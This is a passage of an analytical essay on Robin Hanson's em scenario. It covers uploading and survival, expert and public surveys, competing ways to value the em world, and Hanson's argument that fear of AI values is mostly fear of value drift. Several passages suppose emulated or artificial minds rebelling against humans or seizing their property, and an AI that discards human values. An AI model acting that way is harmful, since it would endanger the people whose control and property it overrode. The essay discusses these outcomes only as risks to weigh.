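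Derek Parfit's answer, as Chalmers describes it, is that identity isn't what matters. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit considers a brain whose two halves go on working in separate bodies. Neither resulting person is identical to the original, but each stands in a relation to the original that Parfit calls R, and R is what people should care about when they care about surviving. Parfit didn't write about uploading there, but his view extends easily to it. On this view, Dave could survive as both BioDave and DigiDave without being identical to either.

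This is Chalmers's preferred reply for the optimist, although it leaves open who would own the person's property, such as a house. The contract lawyer in Hanson's 1994 article avoided that problem by agreeing in advance that her copy would start with nothing. An em economy could settle all such disputes by contract, without anyone having to decide which copy is really the original person.

Parfit's view is more reassuring before a copy is made than when the copy ends. An em about to split off a spur can expect to survive as both. An hour later, when the spur is about to end, no later em will remember that hour. The spur's siblings share its past but don't continue from its current state. If ending a spur is like taking a drug that erases the last hour, the spur loses very little, since the person who wakes up with the gap has survived. If it is like the death of a twin, somebody dies every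 time a spur ends, however calmly. Hanson expects ems to make the first comparison, but this prediction about their attitudes doesn't settle which comparison is right.

The copies' values don't depend on which of them, if any, is the original person. A thousand ems copied from a generous woman all start out generous.

### What philosophers think

Bourget and Chalmers put 100 questions to 1,785 English-speaking philosophers around the world for *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, though not everyone answered every question. The relevant results below, from PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, count everyone who accepted an answer or leaned towards it.

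| Question | Number answering | Leading answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation) | 1,016 | Death 54%, survival 27% |
| Teletransporter (body rebuilt from new matter) | 1,575 | Death 40%, survival 35% |
| What personal identity depends on | 1,615 | Psychology 44%, biology 19%, some further fact 15% |
| Theory of consciousness | 1,020 | Functionalism 33%, dualism 22%, mental states are brain states 13% |

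Twice as many philosophers chose death as survival for uploading, even though psychological theories of identity were the most popular. Those who chose death may have doubted that the emulation would be conscious, or thought that it would be conscious but somebody else. The question had only one pair of answers, survival or death, so we can't tell how many had each doubt. The share choosing death was 14 points lower for the teletransporter, which also destroys the original but produces an ordinary living brain. Some philosophers therefore seem to object to the computer in particular. The gap is only approximate, because the two questions went to different numbers of people.

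In an earlier survey, from 2009, philosophers' answers to such questions closely followed their theories of identity. Chalmers reports that among those who held a psychological view, 67% said that people would survive teletransportation and 22% said they would die. Among those who held a biological view, 12% said people would survive and 70% said they would die.

So the 2020 result is mostly a count of how many philosophers hold each theory. It shows that experts haven't settled the matter and that a confident optimist is in a minority. It is very weak evidence that uploading kills people, because philosophers haven't observed anything about Dave that the rest of us haven't.

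Beliefs about survival could still affect who becomes an em. If most people thought a destructive scan was death, most would refuse it, but Hanson's economy needs only about a thousand originals. They would come largely from the minority who expected to survive. Their copies would wake up with that belief and the originals' memories, so nearly all ems would say they had survived. Chalmers predicts that once people have friends and relatives who have gradually uploaded, doubts about their survival will seem faintly ridiculous. That may well happen, but these ems would say they had survived whether or not the originals had.

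### What neuroscientists think

Whether a scan could capture a person's memories is a more ordinary scientific question. In 2024, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues emailed survey invitations to researchers who had published on the physical traces of memory and to people listed in the programmes of a computational neuroscience conference. They received 312 responses, 33 from the first group and 279 from the second, and about three-quarters of respondents finished the survey.

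Participants imagined that scientists had fixed an animal's brain with chemicals and cooled it, and that the procedure had gone perfectly. The median estimate was a 41% chance that the brain would keep enough information to decode at least some long-term memories. Participants also gave a median 40% chance that scientists could in theory build an emulation that reproduced the animal's long-term memory behaviour if their only recordings of brain activity came from other members of its species. The median rose to 62% if the recordings came from the same animal before it died, which supports recording from the living brain before scanning it.

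Emulating a brain should require far more information than decoding a few memories, so it's suspicious that the first two medians are almost equal. Participants may have been expressing general optimism or pessimism instead of estimating each case. Answers on decoding memories clustered around 10% and 75%, so the median of 41% falls between two groups with very different views. Most participants (70.5%) agreed that long-term memory depends mainly on the connections between neurons and their strengths, but there was no consensus on which features a scan would have to capture.

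The median participant also gave a 50% chance that somebody would have emulated a worm by about 2045, a mouse by 2065 and a human by 2125, and a 10% chance that somebody would have emulated a human by 2075.

Only 12.1% of the memory researchers and 7.3% of the conference group responded, so the sample may be unrepresentative. But the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so it probably didn't attract emulation enthusiasts in particular. A few participants called their own answers "wild speculation" in the comments.

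These are also opinions, but experiments could eventually test them. They bear most on the question of values. If a static scan can recover what an animal learned, it can probably recover a good deal of what a person cares about, since people learn much of that too. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues defined an emulation by its causal structure and behaviour and asked participants to set aside moral and philosophical consequences. A participant could therefore answer 100% to every question and still think the emulation would feel nothing.

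### What the public approves of

Psychologists at the University of Helsinki tested how ordinary people react to uploading in four studies with 952 participants in the United States and Finland (Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?*). Participants read a story in which a scientist sends tiny machines into his brain. The machines replace his neurons one at a time and copy their functions to a computer. His body collapses, and he wakes up inside the computer. Participants then rated statements such as "The scientist acted in a morally correct fashion".

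In one study, 160 visitors to a Finnish library read versions of the story in which the scientist moved into a computer, an android, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain. Approval showed no statistically significant difference between versions. In another study, with 221 participants, it made no significant difference whether his heart kept beating or stopped along with his brain. Personal attitudes predicted approval better. People who cared about moral purity, or who were easily disgusted by sexual matters, tended to condemn the scientist, while science fiction fans tended to approve.

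Laakasuo and colleagues conclude that people don't regard uploading as a kind of suicide, partly because those who condemned suicide approved of uploading more. That finding is doubtful because they describe high scores on their suicide scale as approval of suicide, and high scores went with approval of uploading. If that description is right, those who condemned suicide actually approved of uploading less. The link also stopped being significant once they controlled for other moral attitudes.

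A larger study gives a better estimate of approval. Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues (2023), in *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, gave a similar story to 1,007 English speakers online, who rated their approval from 1 to 7. The average was 4.58 among people who believed nothing survives death, 4.21 among the unsure and 3.91 among believers in an afterlife. All three averages were close to the midpoint of 4, so the public seems more divided than horrified.

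Participants could approve of the story without holding the optimistic view of survival, because they already know from the story that the scientist wakes up in the computer, conscious, and has survived. The researchers also chose a version in which his body dies, to avoid the problem of two copies. That makes sense for a study of attitudes to immortality, but the em economy depends on copying. Someone who approves of one man moving into a computer may feel differently about a firm making a thousand copies of him and deleting most of them by evening.

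The same 1,007 people also answered questions about their personalities. *The dark path to eternal life* (Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues, 2021) found that people who scored higher on Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others for personal gain, approved of uploading more. Psychopathy was not linked to approval. If the people who volunteered for scanning were like those who approved of the story, the first ems might be somewhat more manipulative than average. But approving of a character in a story is very different from volunteering to have one's own brain sliced up, and employers would then choose among the volunteers.

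### If ems are not conscious

On Econlib, Caplan says that Hanson's whole analysis tacitly assumes an extreme version of the view that "ems are just as human as you or me". He argues that if Hanson were agnostic, about half of *The Age of Em* would have been about the lives of biological humans, and he puts the actual share at about 2%. Caplan also asks why anyone should expect mere simulations to be conscious. A reader replied by asking what computers lack that would prevent it, and Chalmers presses the same question against biological theorists of consciousness.

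This criticism does little to weaken the forecast. A copy that drafts good contracts lowers lawyers' wages whether or not it feels anything. The predictions about growth, who gets copied and the crowding out of human workers don't depend on whether copies feel anything either. A forecaster can also reasonably write mostly about whoever does most of the work.

Beliefs about consciousness could affect wages, however. If Hanson's lawyer thought her copy would feel nothing, she would have no reason to insist on decent pay for its sake. She might then agree to more copies on worse terms, and wages could fall to the cost of hardware sooner.

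Caplan's charge is much stronger against Hanson's favourable view of the em world. If ems are not conscious, neither their enormous numbers nor their satisfaction with their work adds to that world's value. Only the lives of biological humans would count, and on Hanson's account those humans would be very rich. Caplan also thinks the scenario is very bright for humans, but he expects ems' lives to be "hard, if not hellish" if they are conscious. Anyone who shares that expectation would be glad to learn that ems are not conscious.

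The good news lasts only while the humans keep their property. Caplan expects humans to stay in charge if the machines have robot-like minds, but he fears that machines with human-like minds will come to see themselves as a separate people and do terrible things to the outnumbered humans who own most of the wealth. Ems' speed makes this worse, because an em running at a thousand times human speed lives through a 25-year generation in about nine days, so about eighty em generations would pass in two calendar years. A 0.1% risk of war with humans in each generation would add up to about 8% over that time, and to 63% over 25 calendar years.

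This danger depends on how ems behave, so it would be just as great if they felt nothing. A faithful copy of an ambitious, resentful man would act on his ambition and resentment whether or not it was conscious. If unconscious ems killed the biological humans, the world would still be full of minds that talked about love and justice as people do, but there would be nobody left whose life could go well.

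## Judging the em world as continuation or loss

Suppose that ems are conscious, that engineers edit them only lightly, and that biological humans keep their property. Trillions of very able people then work long hours for subsistence pay in comfortable virtual surroundings, while a few billion humans live on their investments. Whether this world is good depends on the criteria, as Hanson says in *Choices*, a late chapter of *The Age of Em*. He claims expertise only about what would happen, and in *My Questions For Bryan* he asks critics to judge his forecasts rather than whether the scenario is good. But he also defends the lives ems would lead, and much of his disagreement with his critics comes from using different criteria.

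There are at least four ways to judge the em world. One could add up how well everybody's life goes, or ask the ems whether they are glad to live as they do. One could ask whether people today would approve of it if they knew all about it and thought hard. Or one could look at what happens to the people who are alive when ems arrive.

### Adding up welfare

Adding up welfare strongly favours the em world if ems' lives are even slightly good, and counts strongly against it if they are slightly bad, because there are so many ems. Suppose there are eight billion humans, with an average welfare of 1, and a trillion ems. The humans contribute eight billion units of welfare, and the ems match that if each has a welfare of just 0.008. If each em's welfare is −0.008, the ems' negative total cancels out the humans' contribution.

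*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) lists nine ways in which digital minds could get more welfare than humans out of the same resources. Three clearly apply to lightly edited ems, which are quick to copy, need few resources to maintain and can run fast. If the energy that supports one human for a month could support ten digital minds for a year, it would sustain 120 times as much life. Achievement may be a fourth, since some philosophers count it as part of a good life and employers would choose ems for their drive. Most of the others, such as more intense pleasures or easily satisfied desires, require engineers to design a new kind of mind. So the welfare case for early ems rests mostly on how many there would be.

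The case for welcoming the em world still depends on ems having good lives. Hanson expects them to be mostly content. In Slate Star Codex's summary of his reasons, ems would have no hunger or dirt, almost no petty crime and little unemployment, and those without much leisure would mostly be copies of people who don't miss it. Hanson also thinks readers alarmed by subsistence wages should remember that nearly all humans earned them until a few hundred years ago. Caplan replied that no parent would feel better about a child's poverty on hearing that almost every animal in history had been just as poor.

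Caplan's more serious worry is that owners would motivate ems with pain. Hanson answered that threats of pain seem to help only with the most routine physical work, and that they aren't what drives the few hundred most productive people today. Caplan replied that this research covers workers who are free to quit. He pointed to Stalin's nuclear scientists, who couldn't quit and built a bomb quickly while in fear of their lives. He added that past slave-owners had to guess how much each slave could do, so high quotas led to a lot of pointless punishment, but the owner of a thousand copies of one em would know much better how much each copy could do.

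One weapons programme is weak evidence, but the point about quotas is good. Hanson's picture of contented ems depends on them being free to quit. If they weren't, the em world's total welfare could be hugely negative.

Some philosophers hold a critical-level view, on which a life improves the world only if its total welfare exceeds some positive level, and a life below that level makes the world worse by the shortfall. William MacAskill (2025) points out in *Better Futures* that on such a view, a future full of happy but very short-lived minds might be worse than nothing. Suppose the critical level is one good year. A spur that enjoys its single hour of work falls short by almost the whole year, so a billion happy spurs count as a loss of nearly a billion good years. If the spur's hour is part of a longer life that other copies carry on, the loss disappears. On this view, it therefore matters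 a great deal whether ending a spur is more like forgetting or more like death.

### Whether ems would approve

Hanson mainly advises readers who dislike the em world to look at it in detail from the point of view of its typical residents. In a passage that Slate Star Codex quotes, he asks readers to see what ems enjoy and take pride in, and to listen to their criticisms of our era. He accepts that readers who still reject the em future may be staying true to their core values. But he thinks our lives may differ from ems' lives about as much as farmers' lives differ from ours, and we don't usually let farmers decide whether our lives are worthwhile.

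This advice is good but limited. Readers who imagine drafting contracts for twelve hours imagine their own boredom, but employers would have copied someone who likes the work.

But this kind of approval is very easy to get. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith observes in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* that almost every being is glad that whatever created it didn't create beings with different values instead. If we mistakenly filled the future with minds that wanted as much suffering as possible, they too would be glad that nobody had stopped us, but their approval wouldn't mean we had done well.

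Copying makes ems' approval even weaker evidence. Once employers have filled the workforce with copies of the few ems who like working all night, nearly everyone surveyed will approve of working all night, although nobody's life has improved.

Slate Star Codex describes a pension scheme with a similar problem. Thousands of copies of an em pool their savings, and when they retire, all but one, chosen at random, disappear. The survivor has thousands of times more money than it could have saved alone, and would probably recommend the scheme. The copies may all have agreed to it beforehand, which counts in its favor, but a survey of retired ems would include only the winners.

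Employers could also produce approval directly by editing ems to be satisfied. Shulman and Bostrom consider whether it is wrong to design a mind to consent to its situation. They think this may be less objectionable for a digital mind than for a human child, because programmers have to give a new mind some preferences and may be able to build it without hidden desires that conflict with them. Neither reason applies well to an em, because it already had a character before anyone edited it, and the edit might leave some of its old wishes in place and permanently frustrated.

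Ems' opinions would be much more informative if they were negative. If employers filled the world with ems chosen for loving their work, and those ems still hated their lives, something would have gone badly wrong.

### Whether we would approve on reflection

Carlsmith objects to a common defense of future changes in values, which is that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't force their values on us. He thinks this is the wrong test, since of course we are glad. He would ask whether the Greeks themselves would be glad, after careful reflection, that they hadn't made our values more Greek. On one traditional view, they would, because Aristotle would come to agree that slavery is wrong if somebody explained why. Preventing abolition would therefore have been a mistake by his own standards.

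Hanson can't use this defence, because he thinks values have changed mainly through competition and circumstances rather than reasoning. Carlsmith points out that if the Greeks would still be horrified by us after hearing all our arguments, we should expect to be horrified by our descendants after hearing all of theirs. This gives us no reason to welcome their values. Carlsmith suspects, though, that Hanson overestimates how horrified the Greeks would remain.

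Alexander criticizes people who say that because their ancestors were wrong to resist change, they approve in advance of whatever comes next. He thinks they are imagining values slightly more progressive than their own. He recalls a science fiction story set in an otherwise ordinary space-age future where rape was legal and people considered opposition to it bigotry. Readers were furious with the author just for speculating about it. Alexander argues that people who can approve of all future values only when nobody is allowed to mention the bad ones are not being open-minded. He credits Hanson with describing a future that upsets even people who say value change doesn't bother them.

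Alexander isn't sure that Hanson deserves credit for not being upset. *Brave New World* also has low crime, plenty of food and full employment, but people regard it as a dystopia because they value more than material security. Alexander concedes that our ancestors would be as horrified by us as some of us are by ems, and that a utilitarian would find it hard to object to a world where everyone is happy to work eighteen hours a day. But he suggests that he can admit his values are provincial and arbitrary and still defend them no matter what, because they are his.

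Alexander can appeal to his own values to reject the em world, but anyone can defend their own way of life like this. A Greek slave-owner could have defended slavery this way, and an em could defend the twelve-hour day. Alexander's argument therefore gives people who share his values a reason to resist the em world, but it doesn't show that anyone else should. Carlsmith's test is more demanding because it protects only the values that would survive reflection.

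Hanson thinks the early em world might be acceptable by today's values. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, he says that the people we respect and celebrate today tend to be workaholics, so he can't believe that most of us would find no value in ems who live the same way. He also thinks Alexander gives too little credit to the gains in population, comfort and lifespan that came after humans stopped living as foragers.

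Hanson seems right about individual lives, since few people pity a surgeon or a novelist who works all the time and loves it. But we admire such people partly for what they do for others, and a novelist needs readers who have time to read. A world made up almost entirely of workaholics, copied from about a thousand people, could be much worse than any one of those lives suggests. A reasonable person could decide on reflection that most ems have lives worth living and still regret that almost all lives had become like theirs.

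### Caplan's three questions

None of these standards gives special weight to the people who already exist. In a 2016 Econlib post, Caplan asked Hanson to rate three situations from 0 to 10, with 0 as hell and 10 as paradise. Hanson inferred from the last question that Caplan wanted ratings of the entire future, so he treated 0 as the worst possible case and 10 as the best.

| What Caplan asked about | How Hanson understood it | Rating |
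|---|---|---|
| Earth as it is now | Humans continue without ems or any AI until they naturally go extinct | 2 |
| The age of em as Hanson describes it | Civilisation reaches the em stage and has a decent chance of going further | 5 |
| The same, but humans go extinct within a year | Biological humans die out and ems carry on | 4.9 |

Hanson thinks reaching the em stage adds 3 points and losing all biological humans subtracts 0.1. By these numbers, he would prefer a future with ems followed by certain human extinction to a future without ems. To reverse that preference, someone who accepted his other ratings would have to weight human survival more than thirty times as heavily as he does. The 3 points are a weaker guide to how good he thinks ems' lives would be, because they partly reflect the chance that civilisation will continue after ems.

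Caplan wrote on Econlib that this was the answer he had "expected and feared". He was sure that Hanson would be horrified in practice to see robots kill everyone he knew, and couldn't understand why Hanson didn't try to reconcile that horror with his optimism about the distant future. Caplan wasn't worried that this would happen, but he thought it would be the worst thing that had ever happened, and that even an infinite population of ems wouldn't make up for it.

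Hanson replied that a fall from 5.0 to 4.9 is a huge harm if the total value of the future is huge, which he thinks it is. He also accused Caplan of believing that only creatures made of the right atoms can be conscious or matter morally. The first reply is correct but doesn't address Caplan's complaint, which was that Hanson would accept the harm in exchange for something else. The accusation is fair if Caplan's objection is that ems feel nothing. But someone could think ems matter as much as humans and still refuse to let eight billion people die to make room for them.

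Philosophers call the strictest version of that refusal a person-affecting view. It holds that we have moral reasons to make existing people happy but none to create new happy people, so creating a trillion contented ems couldn't outweigh anyone's death. Shulman and Bostrom point out that it also implies we have no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations, so most people would reject it. A weaker version, which gives existing people extra weight without ignoring new ones, is easier to defend.

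Two of Caplan's readers showed that the extinction of the species is different from the death of its members. One asked how terrible it would be to wake up tomorrow and find that everyone had moved into computers, mentally unchanged, with cheap robot bodies available. If people survive uploading, nobody has died, although the species has gone. The other thought that any society able to scan brains could probably also make sperm and eggs from scratch and bring humans back, although this would not bring back anyone who had died.

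Humans and ems might not have to compete for most of what they want. Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways to divide resources: all to humans, all to digital minds that use them very efficiently, or 99.99% to those minds and 0.01% to humans. The third is about 99.99% as good as possible for somebody who wants the greatest total welfare. It may also be more than 90% as good as possible from an ordinary human point of view, because the economy would be so large that a tiny share would make humans extremely rich.

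Making the arrangement last is harder. In his exchange with Hanson, Caplan supposed that each generation of ems had a 0.5% chance of seizing humanity's property, and put the risk at about 40% per calendar year. If generations last 25 years and ems run at a thousand times human speed, the risk would be about 18%, which is still alarming. Hanson answered that he had offered only "a reasonable hope" that humans would be safe during the em era, and could say little about what came after.

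### How much a partial loss costs

Even if everyone survives, the early em world might lose some of what people value, such as leisure and variety. This loss could be modest or catastrophic, depending on how the things people value combine.

In *Value is Fragile*, an early and influential essay on the danger from AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009) argues that losing just one human value can be enough to ruin the future. He imagines a mind that has nearly all human values but doesn't dislike repetition, so it finds the best experience and replays it forever. Another mind wants the feeling of making a discovery or helping a friend but doesn't care whether it really has, so it lives in a permanent illusion. A third makes real discoveries but isn't conscious, so nobody enjoys them. Yudkowsky claims only that several human values are essential in this way, not that all of them are.

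He concludes that a future will contain almost nothing worthwhile unless whatever shapes it has detailed human values, including the standards by which people criticise and improve their own morals. He replies to people who call such values provincial that anyone who says an alien future would be better than ours is judging it by a standard that also comes from a human brain.

Yudkowsky would be happy with a galaxy full of beings whose pleasures he couldn't understand, as long as they had inherited what matters. Early ems would inherit nearly all of it because they would be copies of people. They would get bored, care whether their friends were real and, if functionalism is right, be conscious. So his argument is a reason to fear an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, and perhaps to fear heavily edited ems, but it's not obviously a reason to object to ems who merely work too much.

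MacAskill develops a related idea in an essay he wrote with Fin Moorhouse, and it is less reassuring about small losses. They suggest that the value of the future may be roughly a product of separate factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity:

V = x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ,

where each x runs from 0, for none of that factor, to 1, for as much as possible. In one of their examples, six factors score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. The average is 0.78, but the product is only 0.021, because one factor is close to zero. They compare this to somebody whose life is going wonderfully except for chronic pain, and whose overall wellbeing may be much closer to an ordinary person's than to that of somebody with everything. They also say that a future of happy and free clones could fall far short of the ideal, which is uncomfortably close to a description of the em world.

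Suppose five things matter: happiness, autonomy, variety, leisure and close relationships. If the em world keeps 80% of each, it has 80% of the possible value if we average them, but 0.8⁵, or about 33%, if we multiply them. The table compares this with other cases.

| What survives | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Ems keep 80% of all five | 80% | 33% |
| Ems keep 80% of four but only 10% of variety | 66% | 4% |
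| A misaligned AI keeps four in full and none of the fifth | 80% | 0% |
| A misaligned AI keeps 2% of all five | 2% | practically 0% |

The product view makes a partial loss among ems comparable to a near-total loss under misaligned AI. If values average, ems who keep 80% of each value lose 20% overall, while the AI in the last row loses 98%, about five times as much. If values multiply, the ems lose 67% and the AI loses practically everything, only one and a half times as much. If copying from a thousand people also destroyed most human variety, the ems would lose 96%, and the two losses would be nearly equal.

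MacAskill measures a future's value by the gambles it would justify. A future worth 33% of the best is as good as a 33% chance of the best future and a 67% chance of extinction. Anyone who would much prefer a guaranteed early em world to that gamble doesn't really believe that such a world has lost two-thirds of the possible value.

Another weakness of the product is that it depends on how we count the factors. If we divide leisure into art and play, and ems keep 80% of each, the product now has six factors and falls from 33% to 26%, even though nothing about ems' lives has changed. The average stays at 80%. MacAskill and Moorhouse offer the product only as a toy model, and it would need a principled list of factors before anyone could trust its percentages.

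A score of 33% is also high in the model. With five factors that each vary randomly between 0 and 1, the average future scores about 3%, and a score of 33% beats more than 99% of futures. And even losses of similar size can leave very different amounts of value. An em world worth 33%, or even 4%, of the best future is still far better than a future worth practically nothing, so someone who holds the product view could fear both outcomes and still have no doubt about which to choose.

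## The argument from emulations to AI

Hanson wouldn't accept the rows about misaligned AI in that comparison, because they assume the AI would keep almost nothing people value. He has argued since 2012 that fear of AI values is mostly fear of having powerful descendants who are unlike us.

### Hanson's premises

Hanson gave the core of the argument in a reply to "Intelligence Explosion", a chapter by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon on the dangers of AI. The reply was later reposted as *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”*. Muehlhauser and Salamon warned that machines better than us at science, manufacturing and strategy would not need to bargain with us, and might destroy what we value as a side effect of doing something else. Hanson quotes this warning but replaces the words for machines with "descendants", and it still makes sense. He concludes that Muehlhauser and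 Salamon are really worried about successors with more power and different values, whether those are machines or "biological meat".

Hanson made the points about ems and about AI's place in society in a later blog post. Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, quotes it in the discussion under his post *A thought on how we describe existential risks from misaligned AI*. Together, the two texts give an argument with four premises.

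1. Human values have changed a great deal, and they changed faster when human power grew faster. They will go on changing.
2. Human culture can produce a very wide range of values, with no obvious limit. Ems would inherit this flexibility, and edits to their brains might add to it.
3. AI systems that replace human workers will, at least at first, fill roles that humans used to fill or roles close to them, so they will have a lot in common with us.
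4. What should worry an older generation is that newcomers have more power and different values. It matters little whether the newcomers are artificial.
5. Therefore most of the fear of AI values is fear of the future in general, and people who worry about value drift have no reason to focus on AI.

In premise 3, Hanson concedes that AI which isn't copied from a brain could in principle have any values at all. He claims only that "in practice, in the shorter run" its values will stay near ours. For the long run he relies on premise 2, that the values of human descendants could also end up anywhere. Neither premise covers the case where AI moves far from human values within a few years, while humans or ems take centuries to move as far. The argument works only if AI values don't diverge from ours much sooner than those of our other descendants would.

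Hanson's 2023 conversation with Katja Grace shows where the two sides disagree. In Lantz's paraphrase, Grace says that she enjoys broccoli and would be happy to start enjoying some other food, but wouldn't want to stop caring whether she enjoyed what she ate. When Hanson asks for an example of a change that would worry her, she suggests AIs that just want to make a profit, and he replies that people already want to make a profit.

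People do seek profit, but most of them also want to spend it on something. Grace was worried about minds that want nothing but profit. Editing could turn an emulated human mind into one like that. An em whose employer has removed every wish except finishing the current task is about as narrow as Grace's AI, even though it had a human childhood. So Hanson is right that human origins don't rule out the outcome she fears, but his answer about profit doesn't show that the outcome would be acceptable.

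### Why speed matters

Parents have always disliked some of their children's values, and Hanson notes in his 2012 comment that they have always tried to pass on their own, with modest success. He thinks more now happens within one lifetime. By his doubling times, given earlier, a farming economy grew by about 5% during a 75-year life, while an industrial economy grows 32-fold. An em economy that doubled every month would grow 32-fold in five months. If values change along with power, people in a fast-growing world will live alongside strangers who in slower times would have been born long after they died.

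Whether faster change makes value drift worse for someone depends on how much they care about different future times. Someone who cares only about next year will see little drift unless change is extremely fast, while someone who cares equally about every century will count the drift whenever it comes. Speed matters most to people in between. For example, someone who cares a lot about the next hundred years but little about what follows would ignore values due to arrive in the year 5000, but would start to worry if the same values were due in 2080.

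Hanson adds that altruists should let their concern for the future fade with the amount of change rather than the number of years. Suppose someone cares half as much about the world after each doubling of the economy. Faster growth then brings strange values sooner, but her concern also fades sooner, so value drift worries her no more than before. On this view, AI doesn't deserve special fear just because it speeds up change.

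This is a reasonable rule for weighing distant generations, but it overlooks people alive now, who would otherwise have died before the strangers arrived and now have to share a world with them. Hanson's own account of conflict between generations is about this overlap. A person who has a pension fund but no wages has good reason to care whether the new owners of most of the economy arrive in her lifetime.

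### How far human values could drift

Garfinkel disagrees with premise 2. He thinks human biology at least strongly biases people toward certain values, and that AI systems wouldn't need to share these biases. Anyone worried about future agents with very different and bad values would then have a good reason to focus on AI.

A simple model shows how much depends on this. Let x be how far a population's values have moved from where they started, along some single dimension, and suppose that each generation

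new x = a · x + a random change of typical size 1.

If a = 1, nothing pulls values back, and the typical distance after n generations is √n. If a = 0.9, each generation loses a tenth of the distance that earlier ones built up, perhaps because children are still born with the same instincts.

| Generations | Typical distance with no pull | Typical distance with a 10% pull |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
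| 4 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 100.0 | 2.3 |

The two populations look almost the same after four generations, but later one of them stops getting further away on average and the other doesn't. We therefore can't tell from a short record of changing values whether there is a limit. The long record is some help, since people still recognise one another's love, grief and envy a few hundred generations after farming began. But the model leaves out selection, which pushes values in one direction and can overcome a weak pull if it is strong enough.

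An unedited em would keep the pull, because its brain is a copy of a human one, but editing might remove it. On this point, the lightly edited ems in Hanson's book are a poor stand-in for AI, and heavily edited ems are much better.

One commenter replying to Garfinkel went further, doubting that human values would drift arbitrarily far without new technology. The commenter thought the values of people 150,000 years ago, people today and even the ems in Hanson's book don't seem very different "on some more absolute scale". Under Hanson's 2012 comment, another reader similarly argued that human generations have disagreed about which god to worship and which enemies to kill, but not about whether to turn the Earth and everyone on it into computer hardware.

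This is the most direct challenge to the parity claim, because it accepts everything Hanson says about past change but denies that the change was large in the relevant sense. It's also hard to settle, because nobody has said what the scale measures. A forager band and a slave-owning empire are very far apart in how people live, but close in what people could come to enjoy or mourn. The parity claim requires only that AI be no further from us than ems are, so a critic who finds foragers, moderns and ems all close together still has to show that AI would be further away.

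### What has driven past change

Garfinkel also questions whether changing values contributed much to the largest changes in how people lived. He doesn't think people took up farming because they had become less egalitarian, fonder of slavery or more willing to risk disease. Technology and economics changed first, and to a significant degree values followed. He guesses that if technology and the economy had stood still, the average society of 1000 AD would have differed less than half as much from the average society of 10,000 BC as it actually did.

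A commenter offered vegetarianism as a counterexample. For centuries it has been far more common in India than in China, even southern China, where the climate and crops are more like India's. Garfinkel called this a good example and accepts that accidents of culture can be important and last more than a thousand years, as Christianity has in Europe, but he thinks technology matters more over longer periods. He adds that random drift might become more important if competition between societies weakened.

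If Garfinkel is right about history, that supports Hanson's argument in one way. The economic pressure that would produce hard-working, obedient ems would also act on AI systems doing the same jobs, so the two workforces might come to behave alike, whatever they started as. But competition for jobs mainly shapes how workers behave at work. An em that saved enough to retire would probably want company and somewhere pleasant to live. Competition gives us no reason to expect the same of an AI with resources to spare.

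### Prejudice or uncertainty

Hanson also has a psychological explanation for why people fear AI more than they fear their own descendants. In a passage that Carlsmith quotes, he says that news of AIs that may become very capable and very different from us, possibly fast, sets off a general fear of difference. In Carlsmith's reconstruction of the charge, people who worry about AI think that AIs are more likely than future humans to kill everyone, overthrow governments and steal property, and more likely to have values that would make the future almost worthless. Hanson denies both claims, so he needs another explanation for the extra fear.

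The argument from emulations mainly concerns the second of these beliefs. Ems could be peaceful or murderous whether or not they fill the future with values we dislike. Someone could accept everything Hanson says about value drift and still fear AI, only because she expects it to take power by force.

Another explanation of the extra fear has nothing to do with prejudice. In another of his forum posts, Garfinkel observes that people who study threats to human survival tend to worry most about the ones that are hardest to analyse. He thinks it can be reasonable to put the chance of disaster at something like 10% on first hearing of a new threat. Careful study would usually lower that estimate, so there might be a 90% chance that we would end up less worried if we understood the threat much better. Scientists can use tested models and long records to study climate change, but for misaligned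 AI they have analogies, abstract arguments and experiments on systems that may be quite unlike later ones, so the worry remains.

The same reasoning applies to human descendants, about whom we have thousands of years of evidence. It can be sensible to fear AI values more even if they turn out to be no worse, just as it's sensible to be more careful with an unlabelled bottle than with a bottle of weak bleach. So the parity claim needs evidence that would let us expect equal outcomes, and Hanson offers such evidence for AI only in premise 3.

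### Four ways to answer

People can accept or reject an em future and an AI future separately, so four positions are possible. Accepting a future here means thinking it good enough that we needn't go to great lengths to prevent it.

| Position | Who comes closest | What it commits them to |
|---|---|---|
| Accept both | Hanson | Successors needn't share many of our values for the future to go well |
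| Accept ems, reject AI | Several of Hanson's online critics | Some difference between ems and AI matters, apart from strange values |
| Reject ems, accept AI | Caplan, in part | Human-like minds are the more dangerous kind |
| Reject both | Bostrom, Alexander | Competition itself needs controlling, whoever is competing |

Hanson's acceptance of the em future is lukewarm, as his rating of 5 out of 10 suggests. He just thinks the alternatives are worse.

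Critics who accept ems but not AI have the most to explain, and several have tried to justify the distinction. A reply to the 2012 comment points out that engineers must somehow give an AI its values, whereas an em already has them. It also argues that Hanson misread Muehlhauser and Salamon as being wary even of exact emulations of human brains, when they were probably discussing AI loosely inspired by the brain. If so, they may also accept ems but not AI. A commenter on Grace's *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* sees digital humans as a possible solution to the alignment problem and regrets that AI looks likely to arrive first.

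Caplan fits his row only loosely, since he expects the em economy to be very good for biological humans. But he fears rebellion from human-like minds rather than robot-like ones, so he is judging machines by whether they would obey. An obedient machine with negligible values would suit him well, as long as humans still decided what it was for.

Alexander sees little difference between robots and heavily edited ems, so he rejects both futures for much the same reason. Bostrom would use a singleton to limit competition, and his argument for one also applies to biological humans.

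The parity claim rules out only the second row. Someone who accepts it can welcome both futures, fear both, or fear AI less.

### Which fear should change

The parity claim is that ems and AI are equally dangerous, which leaves open how dangerous they are. Hanson uses it as a reason to relax about AI, and that follows if we're already sure that ems are fine. But someone who was sure that AI would be a disaster could use the same claim to conclude that ems would be one too.

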